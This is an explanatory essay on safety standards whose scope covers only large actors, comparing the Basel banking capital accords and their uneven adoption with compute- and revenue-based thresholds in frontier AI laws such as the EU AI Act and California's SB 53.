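# Safety standards that bind only large actors, and what smaller actors do about them

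## What it means for a standard to cover only large actors

Some safety standards bind only part of a field, usually its largest firms. The Basel accords, a series of international agreements on how much capital banks must hold against losses, are a long-running example. Central bankers and bank supervisors wrote them for banks that do business across borders. Most laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) similarly apply only to developers above a certain amount of computing power or revenue.

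A standard that covers only large actors can leave out a small bank in Ethiopia that takes deposits and lends them out at home, or an AI company whose largest model took slightly less computing power to train than the legal cut-off. Ethiopia has no seat on the Basel Committee, which issues the banking accords, so neither the bank nor its government has promised to follow them. Either firm may ignore the standard in its field, or follow some of it because a regulator, a customer or its own managers want it to. Either might also pick up business that larger competitors drop once the rules make it expensive. Firms outside a narrow standard can fail or cause harm too, so how much safety the standard delivers depends partly on how they respond.

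According to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, which summarises Oxford research on eleven poorer countries and regions, Ethiopia was the only one that had implemented no part of the two later Basel accords by January 2019. Neighbouring Kenya had started implementing them by 2015. Two banks of the same size and business, one on each side of the border, could therefore have faced quite different rules, although the accords bound neither.

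A standard's scope is the set of actors it binds. Those actors are covered actors, and all others are uncovered actors. When a measured value such as assets, revenue or computing power decides whether an actor is covered, that value is the threshold.

### The Basel accords and where their force comes from

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets. The committee is based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel and says it has since grown to 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

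The Basel Committee published the first capital accord, Basel I, in July 1988. The Latin American debt crisis had heightened the Committee's concern that the main international banks were running down their capital while their risks grew. The accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), set a minimum capital level of 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. The Committee wanted to make the international banking system sounder and to make competition fairer between banks from countries with different capital rules. The second aim partly explains why the accord was written for international banks, because a bank that doesn't compete with foreign banks cannot take business from them by holding less capital.

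Basel II followed in June 2004. It made the risk weights finer and gave banks more room to use their own risk models, which a 1996 amendment had first allowed for trading risks. It also added two "pillars", review by supervisors and public disclosure. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too few liquid assets. In Basel III, issued in December 2010, the Committee demanded more and better capital, added buffers above the minimum, and required enough liquid assets to last through 30 days of stress. It also placed extra requirements on systemically important banks and introduced a leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights. A last round of reforms in 2017 limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

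Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to putting the standards into domestic rules, each through its own procedure. In the US, four federal agencies finalised rules in 1989 that applied Basel I to banks, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. Putting the standards into domestic rules can take a long time. The Committee finished Basel III in 2017, but the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* still lists the US rules to implement the final part, which Americans call the "Basel III Endgame", as proposals.

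A government outside the Basel Committee can adopt its standards through national regulation, as members do, without anyone's permission. The Committee encouraged this from the start by sending the 1988 text to supervisors worldwide, though it had internationally operating banks in mind. A later Basel standard, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Scope of application and implementation timeline* (2016), allows supervisors to apply it to other banks too, so that domestic and cross-border banks compete on equal terms. Fair competition can therefore be a reason for a wide scope as well as a narrow one.

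### Two ratios for one small bank

Suppose the Ethiopian bank has assets of 100 million in local currency, no off-balance-sheet commitments, and 5 million of capital, all of it shareholders' equity. This example uses the 1988 risk weights, which are the simplest version. They assign a weight of zero to a bank's local-currency claims on its own government if the bank also funds those claims in that currency.

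| Asset | Amount (millions) | Risk weight | Weighted amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Short-term deposits at other banks | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to businesses | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 52 |

The risk-based capital ratio divides capital by weighted assets:

5 ÷ 52 = 9.6%

The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, without weights:

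5 ÷ 100 = 5%

So the bank meets the 8% minimum of 1988. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* keeps the 8% minimum for total capital but adds a 2.5% buffer, and a bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on payouts to shareholders. On the same weights, this bank would need 10.5% of 52 million, or about 5.5 million, to avoid those limits. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* sets a lower minimum of 3% of total exposures, a measure that also counts off-balance-sheet items, and our bank passes easily.

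If the bank then sells its government bonds and lends the 20 million to businesses, its weighted assets rise to 72 million and its risk-based ratio drops to 6.9%, below the minimum. The leverage ratio stays at 5% because total assets have not changed. Its weakness is that it ignores differences in risk, but this also means a bank cannot improve it by understating how risky its loans are. The Committee treats it as a simple backstop to the risk-based ratio.

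### Which banks are in scope

Under the Basel Committee's *Scope and definitions*, the accords apply to internationally active banks, and each country decides which of its banks qualify. These banks tend to be large, but size is not the test, so it is not quite right to describe the accords as rules for "significant institutions" or just for big banks, as people sometimes do. A big bank with purely domestic business may fall outside the framework. A small subsidiary of an international group still counts towards the group's ratio, because the group must add up its subsidiaries' assets and capital before calculating that ratio.

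"Significant institution" is the euro-area term for a bank that the European Central Bank supervises directly, mainly because of its size. National authorities supervise the others. The label determines who supervises a bank, not which capital rules it must meet. Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil of the BIS explain in *Simple, resilient and proportional* that the EU applies broadly similar capital, leverage and liquidity requirements to all banks, and relieves small ones mainly through simpler reporting and disclosure. This difference in scope from the Basel standards dates back to the first accord in 1988, when the Basel Committee noted that the European Community was designing its rules for credit institutions in general. A small German savings bank with no foreign business is therefore bound by EU law even though the Basel text doesn't cover it.

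The Basel Committee's Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, first published in 1997, do concern every bank in every country. They set minimum standards for supervisors and the banks they oversee. They also include proportionality, which means matching how demanding the rules are to a bank's size, complexity and risk. The Committee's *Joint BCBS-BCG statement on proportionality* (2019) supports the same practice for the rest of the framework, provided lighter rules do not leave banks less resilient.

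### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

In AI law, whether a standard covers a developer depends largely on how much computation goes into its models, much as coverage in banking depends on cross-border business. A frontier developer is one whose models exceed a legal threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. A large frontier developer also exceeds a revenue threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, more often called a frontier safety framework.

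Companies wrote these frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. A framework typically begins with ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. For each danger, most developers set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger protection. This is separate from the legal threshold, which decides whether the developer is covered. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, in the edition METR read, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

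The rest of the framework sets out how the developer will find out whether a model has reached such a level and what it will do then. The developer states when it will test and commits to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It describes how it will block dangerous uses and, in many cases, when it would halt deployment or even development. It also arranges for some oversight by a board or outsiders, and for updates to the framework.

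In banking, supervisors designed the Basel ratios and national rules then imposed them on banks. AI companies drafted their own frameworks first, and legislators later made something similar compulsory for the largest. A small developer may therefore have written its framework before the law for larger firms existed, and without being influenced by it.

### What can happen to an uncovered actor

A spillover is any effect of a standard on actors outside its scope. For the bank and the AI company, there are five main possible spillovers, and several can happen at once.

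- The government applies the standard to them anyway. This is extension, and it is common in banking. According to FSI's *Basel Framework* (2019), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, a number of jurisdictions apply some or all of the framework to banks that are not internationally active. The extended rule can be stricter than the original. A regulatory-alert summary of the Bank of Albania's *Regulation 63/2020 on the Leverage Ratio of Banks* (2020) gives a minimum of 5.75% for all licensed banks. The bank in the example, at 5%, would satisfy the Basel minimum and fail the Albanian one.
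- They adopt all or part of the standard by choice, which is voluntary uptake. "Part" is the likelier case for a small bank, given that the Basel Framework runs to about 1,850 pages, by the count that Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, offered as head of the BIS. A small AI developer might likewise borrow the tests for cyberattack skills and skip everything else.
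- Someone they depend on insists. A corporate customer could write safety testing into a contract, an insurer could charge more without it, and a court could take the practice of large firms as the measure of reasonable care. In banking some of this pressure falls on governments first, since the World Bank and the IMF routinely assess countries against the Core Principles.
- Nothing changes. This outcome is easy to undercount, because a firm that ignores a standard seldom announces it.
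- They grow into the space that covered actors leave. If covered banks cut a certain kind of lending by 100 million and uncovered banks expand it by 30 million in response, the leakage is 30%.

When a small actor follows a standard written for large ones, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether a government extended the standard to it or it adopted the standard voluntarily. If a small Kenyan bank reports a Basel ratio because its regulator demands one, that is evidence of what governments do with a standard, but little evidence of what small banks would choose.

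Leakage is not always harmful. Hernández de Cos cites studies in which banks under stricter requirements lent less, while less affected and better capitalised banks lent more and non-banks filled at least some of the gap. He takes this as part of the case that the reforms did not reduce the overall supply of credit, but in the same speech he raises the concern that risks may have moved to sectors with weaker controls. Both can be true. For safety, who makes the new loans matters more than the total amount lent, because a well-capitalised bank can absorb a bad loan that would bankrupt a thinly funded finance company.

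The idea applies only partly to AI. A borrower can spend a loan from a small lender just as well as one from a large lender, but someone whom a covered developer turns away needs an uncovered developer whose model is good enough for the task. If no such model exists, the activity does not shift to uncovered developers.

### Uptake on paper and uptake in conduct

A country can adopt the 8% rule, and a bank can report that it complies, without anyone behaving differently. Suppose the regulator has nobody to inspect loan files, and the example bank, in its original state, records 20 million of business loans as home mortgages. Its weighted assets fall from 52 million to 42 million and its risk-based ratio rises from 9.6% to 11.9%, although its loans are no safer and it has raised no capital. Its leverage ratio stays at 5%.

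The bank may also have stood at 9.6% before the rule took effect, in which case it can comply honestly without changing anything. To show that the rule changed the bank's conduct, a researcher needs to know what the bank held before, and preferably how similar banks not subject to the rule behaved over the same years.

Poor supervision makes the first problem more likely, and the Global Economic Governance Programme reports that limited supervisory capacity and gaps in credit ratings and credit information are often acute constraints in poorer countries. But the banks covered by the standard are not a reliable benchmark. During the financial crisis, many observers stopped believing banks' risk-weighted ratios, and the Basel Committee's analyses found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their weighted assets. Unreliable figures from small banks therefore do not alone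 show that those banks take the standard less seriously than large ones do.

A standard may also change conduct without producing the intended result. The Oxford programme found surprisingly little empirical evidence that complying with the Core Principles improves financial stability, even though governments and international lenders treat them as the minimum for sound supervision.

With AI, it is harder to measure the difference between what companies write and what they do. A supervisor can check a bank by recomputing a ratio from its balance sheet, but a safety framework provides no such figure, and its contents vary from company to company. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that all included safeguards on deployment, but only eight included conditions for halting development. Some of the text also describes work not yet done. For example, Magic, a developer of coding models,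 committed to building detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed a frontier model. Better evidence of what a company does would be a test completed before a release, a release held back because of the result, or money spent on protecting model weights.

The wording of the Californian law separates the two kinds of uptake fairly well. Writing and publishing a framework produces a document, while implementing and complying with it requires the company to act. A developer the law doesn't cover can voluntarily write and publish a framework, but that clause gives no one the power to make the developer implement it or comply with it.

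## Where banking and AI rules draw the line, and why

A bank below a threshold usually still has to meet a simpler set of capital rules, whereas an AI developer below a threshold in American law often has no safety duties at all. "Uncovered" therefore means a smaller exemption for a bank than for an AI company, and much of the evidence about small banks comes from firms still subject to some other capital rule.

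### Size, complexity and risk in banking rules

The EU applies much the same capital rules to all its banks, but it allows simpler reporting for those it classes as "small and non-complex", which depends on more than size. A bank qualifies if its assets average no more than €5 billion, its trading book is small, it uses no internal models to set its capital, and it does most of its business inside the European Economic Area.

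The US has had four categories of large bank since 2019. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026) gives the thresholds:

| Category | Banks it includes |
|---|---|
| I | US global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would most endanger the financial system |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
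| IV | At least $100 billion in assets and none of the above |

The scheme starts at $100 billion in assets. Above that, the other measures account for risks that size alone doesn't reflect. One is short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large investors who can withdraw it quickly in a panic. A bank with $150 billion in assets and $80 billion in cross-border activity is in Category II, while a purely domestic bank four times its size may be in Category III. Banks below $100 billion generally use the "standardised approach", a list of fixed risk weights. Those with less than $10 billion may choose a single leverage ratio instead, if they hold enough capital.

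Britain and Switzerland also let small banks choose a simpler regime. The British one is for "small domestic deposit takers" with up to £20 billion in assets, mostly British borrowers, little trading and no internal models for credit risk. The Swiss one is open to banks in the two smallest of the supervisor's five size categories. Banks that choose it no longer have to calculate risk-weighted assets, but they must keep a leverage ratio of at least 8% and hold more liquid assets than the ordinary minimum. The small bank in the earlier example would be small enough for the Swiss regime, but its leverage ratio of 5% would be too low.

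China and Brazil assign banks to tiers. China has three, and the one with the lightest rules is for banks with exposures below 10 billion yuan and no claims or debts abroad, so a single foreign loan can move a tiny bank into the middle tier. Banks with exposures of 500 billion yuan are in the top tier, and smaller banks can be placed there if they have a large foreign business. Brazil sets its size thresholds relative to GDP. Its top segment is for institutions whose size is at least 10% of GDP or that have substantial international business, and its two lowest segments are for institutions below 0.1% of GDP. The lowest segment, which has the simplest rules, is for credit cooperatives and other non-bank lenders, while small commercial banks stay one segment higher.

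In five of these six systems, all except Switzerland's, foreign business can bring a bank under the stricter rules. This follows the logic of the Basel accords, though the five systems differ on how much foreign business is enough to do so.

### The American line moves from $100 billion to $700 billion

In July 2023 the three federal banking agencies proposed to apply the last part of Basel III in full to all four categories of large banks, which start at $100 billion in assets. Most of the added capital would have fallen on Categories I and II. But the smaller banks in Categories III and IV would have had to build a new, parallel set of capital calculations, according to *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a review by the law firm Debevoise.

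After heavy criticism, the agencies rescinded that proposal, and in March 2026 they issued a new one that would bind only banks in Categories I and II. Debevoise counts nine holding companies in these categories, eight of which are included because they are G-SIBs, regardless of their assets. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes the categories as banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which is only an approximation. Other banks may opt in. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, says the proposal would impose no requirements on community banks that don't opt in.

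A bank with $300 billion in assets would have had to comply with the 2023 version, but not with this one. A companion proposal would still make Category III and IV banks count most unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. Most of these banks can leave them out today. Any bank with a large enough trading business, whatever its category, would also have to use the new rules for trading risk. The agencies are in effect setting a separate threshold for each rule, and are lowering some of them for mid-sized banks while raising the best-known one.

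The new Basel proposal would also raise capital requirements far less than the 2023 plan for the banks it still covers. The agencies estimate, in figures Debevoise reproduces, that it would raise the nine holding companies' requirement for common equity, the best-quality capital, by 1.4%. The 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The report also says requirements would now fall by about 5%, but that figure includes planned changes to the G-SIB surcharge and the stress tests. The agencies put the combined effect at a 4.8% cut.

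The Federal Reserve's Basel bank capital rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported for Reuters that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year.

The category thresholds may change too. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June that banks hoped the agencies would index the thresholds to economic growth. The March proposal already ties nine other dollar amounts to consumer prices and updates them every two years.

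The choice of index matters because a fixed threshold widens a rule's scope every year without anyone deciding to widen it. A bank with $95 billion in assets that grows 5% a year, in step with the economy, passes a fixed $100 billion threshold in its second year. If the threshold rises 2.5% a year with prices, the bank passes it in the third year. If the threshold rises with the economy, as a share-of-GDP test like Brazil's does automatically, the bank never passes it.

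### Triggers and duties in AI law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. No American state law in the comparison covers as many models or kinds of harm.

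The EU also has a lower tier of rules for general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under the European Commission's guidance, this tier usually starts at 10^23 FLOP. The duties are mostly about providing information, but they make the European scheme look more like banking, where small actors have lighter rules instead of none.

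California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets two thresholds. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. It must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. Only large frontier developers must have a frontier safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

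New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined the largest developers by how much they spent on compute. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Some duties differ from California's. CSIS notes that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and, unlike California, does not protect whistleblowers. An early version of the New York bill also required outside evaluators. Legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition, and developers now only have to disclose whether they used them.

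CSIS describes Illinois's SB 315, which had won approval by June 2026, as similar in structure to the other two laws but with mandatory third-party evaluation. A company that complies with all three may therefore have to hire an outside evaluator only because of the Illinois law.

No federal statute contained a binding compute threshold by June 2026, when the CSIS comparison ends. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had imposed obligations on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws. An executive order in June set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The same month the government issued one binding measure, an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable,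 two Anthropic models. The directive named the models instead of setting a threshold, which is precise but works only for models the government already knows about.

If Congress passes the kind of law the White House recommended, a single federal threshold could replace the state thresholds, or the state thresholds could disappear without a replacement. CSIS sees the elements that the state laws share as a possible blueprint for a federal threshold.

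### Working out which models a law covers

A rule of thumb estimates a model's training compute from two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

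6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table adds two larger models and shows how each law would treat them.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Lower tier only | Outside |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | Outside |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Above the compute line; framework duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |

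The largest model would probably fall under the Illinois law too, since that law has a similar structure. The middle model falls in the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks to sell it in Europe, but would not need a framework for it under California or New York law. The smallest model is not far below the European threshold, and would cross it if the same 70 billion parameters were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

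The formula covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but the laws also count later training. This omission hardly mattered until recently. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that people once expected later training to take about 1% of the compute, but that observers by 2025 put it at 10 to 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and later training is 1% of the total, the model stays under the American line. If later training is 15%, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP and the model is over it.

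A model's total number of parameters can also be a poor guide to its training compute. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, and N in the formula counts only the parameters in that part. If a model has a trillion parameters but only 50 billion are active for any one token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It would fall in the EU's lower tier with the 70-billion-parameter model, even though it has as many parameters as the largest model in the table.

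### Why leave small actors out?

One argument for a narrow scope is that a few actors carry most of the risk. The agencies estimate that the nine American bank holding companies in Categories I and II have about $7.7 trillion in combined risk-weighted assets. In AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A law covering those firms would cover the most capable models and, for now, probably most of the capacity for catastrophic harm.

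The argument for binding only large actors is stronger in banking than in AI. A bank's size measures fairly directly what others could lose if it fails, because its debts are other people's deposits and investments. Training compute is an input that imperfectly predicts what a model can do, and a model's capabilities only partly determine how much harm it will cause.

Compliance also has fixed costs. If writing a safety framework, testing models against it and reporting the results costs $2 million a year regardless of company size, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 40% for one that earns $5 million. The small developer may drop the product or sell itself to a larger company, in which case the rule reduces competition without making any model safer. Actual costs would depend on the duties, since publishing a short summary is cheap but an outside evaluation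 of every model may be expensive.

Supervisors have limited time too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that government expertise in frontier AI will stay scarce even if money does not, and that covering more companies would draw officials away from the systems that most need attention. A small office can read ten frameworks closely and follow up with questions, but with five hundred it might do little more than check that each one exists. Banking supervisors face the same constraint when they have to choose between examining a G-SIB's models and reading the reports of several hundred savings banks.

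These arguments support lighter duties for small actors more clearly than they support exempting them entirely. If cost is the problem, regulators can solve much of it by choosing a cheap duty, such as incident reporting. Nearly all the banking systems described above keep some minimum requirements for their smallest banks.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Critics of frontier AI laws often say that the rules protect the large companies they are meant to restrain. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make this case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI start-ups and gains if the law exempts them, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

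Critics of compute and training-cost thresholds argue that they don't separate small developers from large ones, because a start-up has to train expensive models to compete at all. A young company may spend $100 million on a model long before it has many customers or a legal department. A law that copies the largest developers' existing safety frameworks requires little new work from those developers but a lot from a newcomer.

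California's revenue test addresses much of this concern. A start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP with little revenue has to publish some facts and report incidents, but it does not need a framework. A company does take on a new burden when it crosses the $500 million line, just as it begins to challenge the incumbents. But by then it can afford lawyers, and on the hypothetical figure above, the cost would be a small fraction of its income.

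In banking the complaint tends to run the other way, with large banks objecting that smaller competitors get off lightly.

### False security and the veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, using compute that cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and be able to shut a model down fully. The state attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's failure led to such harm.

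Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in his veto message to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Taken at face value, this is an argument for a wider law, or for one that follows how people use AI. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is neither. It keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds a revenue test. The main difference is lighter duties. The law drops the shutdown requirement and, according to CSIS, chiefly makes developers disclose what they do to prevent catastrophes. A working group that Newsom commissioned after the veto had recommended this kind of transparency.

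SB 53 therefore leaves his objection about small models standing. Its defenders can reply that regulating only the largest developers need not imply that everyone else is safe, and that courts can still hold an uncovered developer to the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to show governments and the public what the most advanced systems can do. The largest developers are the natural place to start looking for that information. This is a decent reply as long as officials use what they learn. If frontier models turn out to have a dangerous ability that smaller models will soon share, publishing a report about the frontier models does not restrain the smaller ones.

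### Alike in ability, different in law

Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full o1 in both fields. These models also improve with more computing time per answer, which training compute does not measure. Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, but SB 1047's would have had this problem from the start.

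Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a bank with $99 billion in assets is about as dangerous as one with $101 billion. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving officials discretion, as the EU does when it lets them designate a smaller model. But a developer then can't be sure from its own records whether the law will apply.

A law could instead cover any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution about this approach. There is no agreed way yet to measure such abilities, and developers would have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought new duties.

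### Model, company or revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law target companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the amount is only an illustration. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science and technology office.

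Part of their case is practical. To apply a compute threshold, an official has to decide which computation counts when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, or when a model goes on learning after release. Two states could decide differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered. Developers could also arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. A company's annual spending is easier to define and changes more slowly than training methods.

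They also argue that many dangers are not tied to any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one system, with none of them above a compute threshold. A rule that covers the whole company can address these cases. Banking supervisors similarly oversee the whole bank, because a bank that fails to control its traders is dangerous whatever they trade.

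The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to split the spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators, in banking and other fields, already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be hard to hide with so few frontier developers.

Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue, partly because costs are hard to assign now that many developers start from somebody else's model. If one company spends $40 million on pretraining and another adds $10 million of fine-tuning, it is unclear how much the second company's model cost. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of a small reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built on an open model from Meta. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion.

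The compute formula gives a similar result. They estimate that the run used about a million worked examples on a 70-billion-parameter model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the run took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than the EU's systemic-risk line. Under a European Commission rule, a company that modifies another's model generally counts as its developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule settles who is responsible, but nearly all fine-tuning falls below its threshold.

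Revenue is easier to look up, and a company with plenty of it can pay for compliance. But it says little about danger. Four imaginary companies show how far the tests diverge:

- An incumbent has $20 billion in revenue, spends $8 billion on AI research and trained its largest model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A newcomer with rich investors has $20 million in revenue, spends $2 billion and trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
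- An efficient rival has $600 million in revenue, spends $700 million and needed only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A fine-tuner has $20 million in revenue, spends $10 million and adapts an open model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Company | EU systemic risk (10^25) | California frontier developer (10^26) | California large frontier developer | Revenue alone ($500 million) | AI research spending ($1 billion) |
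|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient rival | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuner | No | No | No | No | No |

A revenue test misses the newcomer altogether, even if its model is as dangerous as the incumbent's. As long as sales stayed low, the newcomer could even use the model heavily in-house, for example to trade on financial markets, and still not be covered. California's combination leaves the newcomer with only the basic duties. The spending test covers the newcomer fully but exempts the efficient rival. Only the European threshold covers all three companies that trained a large model of their own.

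The level of a threshold can matter as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a revenue threshold of $100 billion and a Colorado one of $5 million. The Texas threshold would exempt a specialised AI developer, however capable its models, until it earned as much as the largest technology companies. The Colorado threshold would cover many start-ups. They object to the Colorado figure but accept that the Texas one would still separate small developers from large ones. Their stake shows most here, because a threshold that high would also protect much larger companies.

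A law can also combine tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate everything risky the company does, including its handling of smaller models. California's law partly follows this approach. It uses a compute test to identify the developer and imposes duties on how the developer runs its business.

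None of these tests covers a developer who fine-tunes an existing model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this gap could become serious if models well behind the frontier gain dangerous abilities, and say they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of second-rank firms had such models, a separate law for those firms might work. If the models spread further, governments could restrict who may possess them, but this would greatly reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries joined in. They most readily endorse investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack, which does not depend on knowing who built the model.

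## How Basel rules spread to countries and banks they did not bind

Few governments have a seat on the Basel Committee, but most have copied at least some of its rules. Banks in those countries usually have to follow whichever rules their government chose.

### Counting the adopters

About 120 countries were using Basel I by 2005, according to earlier research cited in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017). *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) puts the number at 125.

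The evidence on the later accords is more detailed. Each year from 2012, the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) asked supervisors outside the Committee which parts of Basel II and III they had introduced. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and counted a component as adopted once a country had published a final rule. These are their results for 100 jurisdictions in 2015. The averages for adopters alone can be calculated from the other figures.

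| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with at least one component | 71 | 41 |
| Jurisdictions with none | 29 | 59 |
| Jurisdictions with only one or two | 18 | 16 |
| Average, all 100 jurisdictions | 3.52 of 10 | 1.34 of 8 |
| Average, adopters only | about 5 of 10 | about 3.3 of 8 |

Jones and Zeitz call this adoption "shallow and highly selective". That seems fair for Basel III, though the accord was then only about four years old. For Basel II, the index makes adoption look shallower than it was, because several of the ten components are alternatives to one another. Three are methods for measuring credit risk, three are for operational risk (losses from failed processes, staff or systems) and two are for market risk (losses when prices move). The last two are the pillars on supervision and disclosure. A country that picks one method for each risk and adopts both pillars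 has a complete version of Basel II but scores only five out of ten. Many adopters did have gaps, though, as only 39 of the 71 had adopted something from all three pillars (the first is the capital requirements).

The data are also limited because supervisors answered voluntarily and nobody verified their answers, although spot checks of national laws suggest that the answers were generally accurate. Supervisors with something to report were perhaps more likely to reply, so true adoption may be lower. The figures go out of date quickly. In 2015 Ghana was one of ten jurisdictions that had taken no steps towards Basel II, but by 2019 te Velde listed it among the more ambitious adopters.

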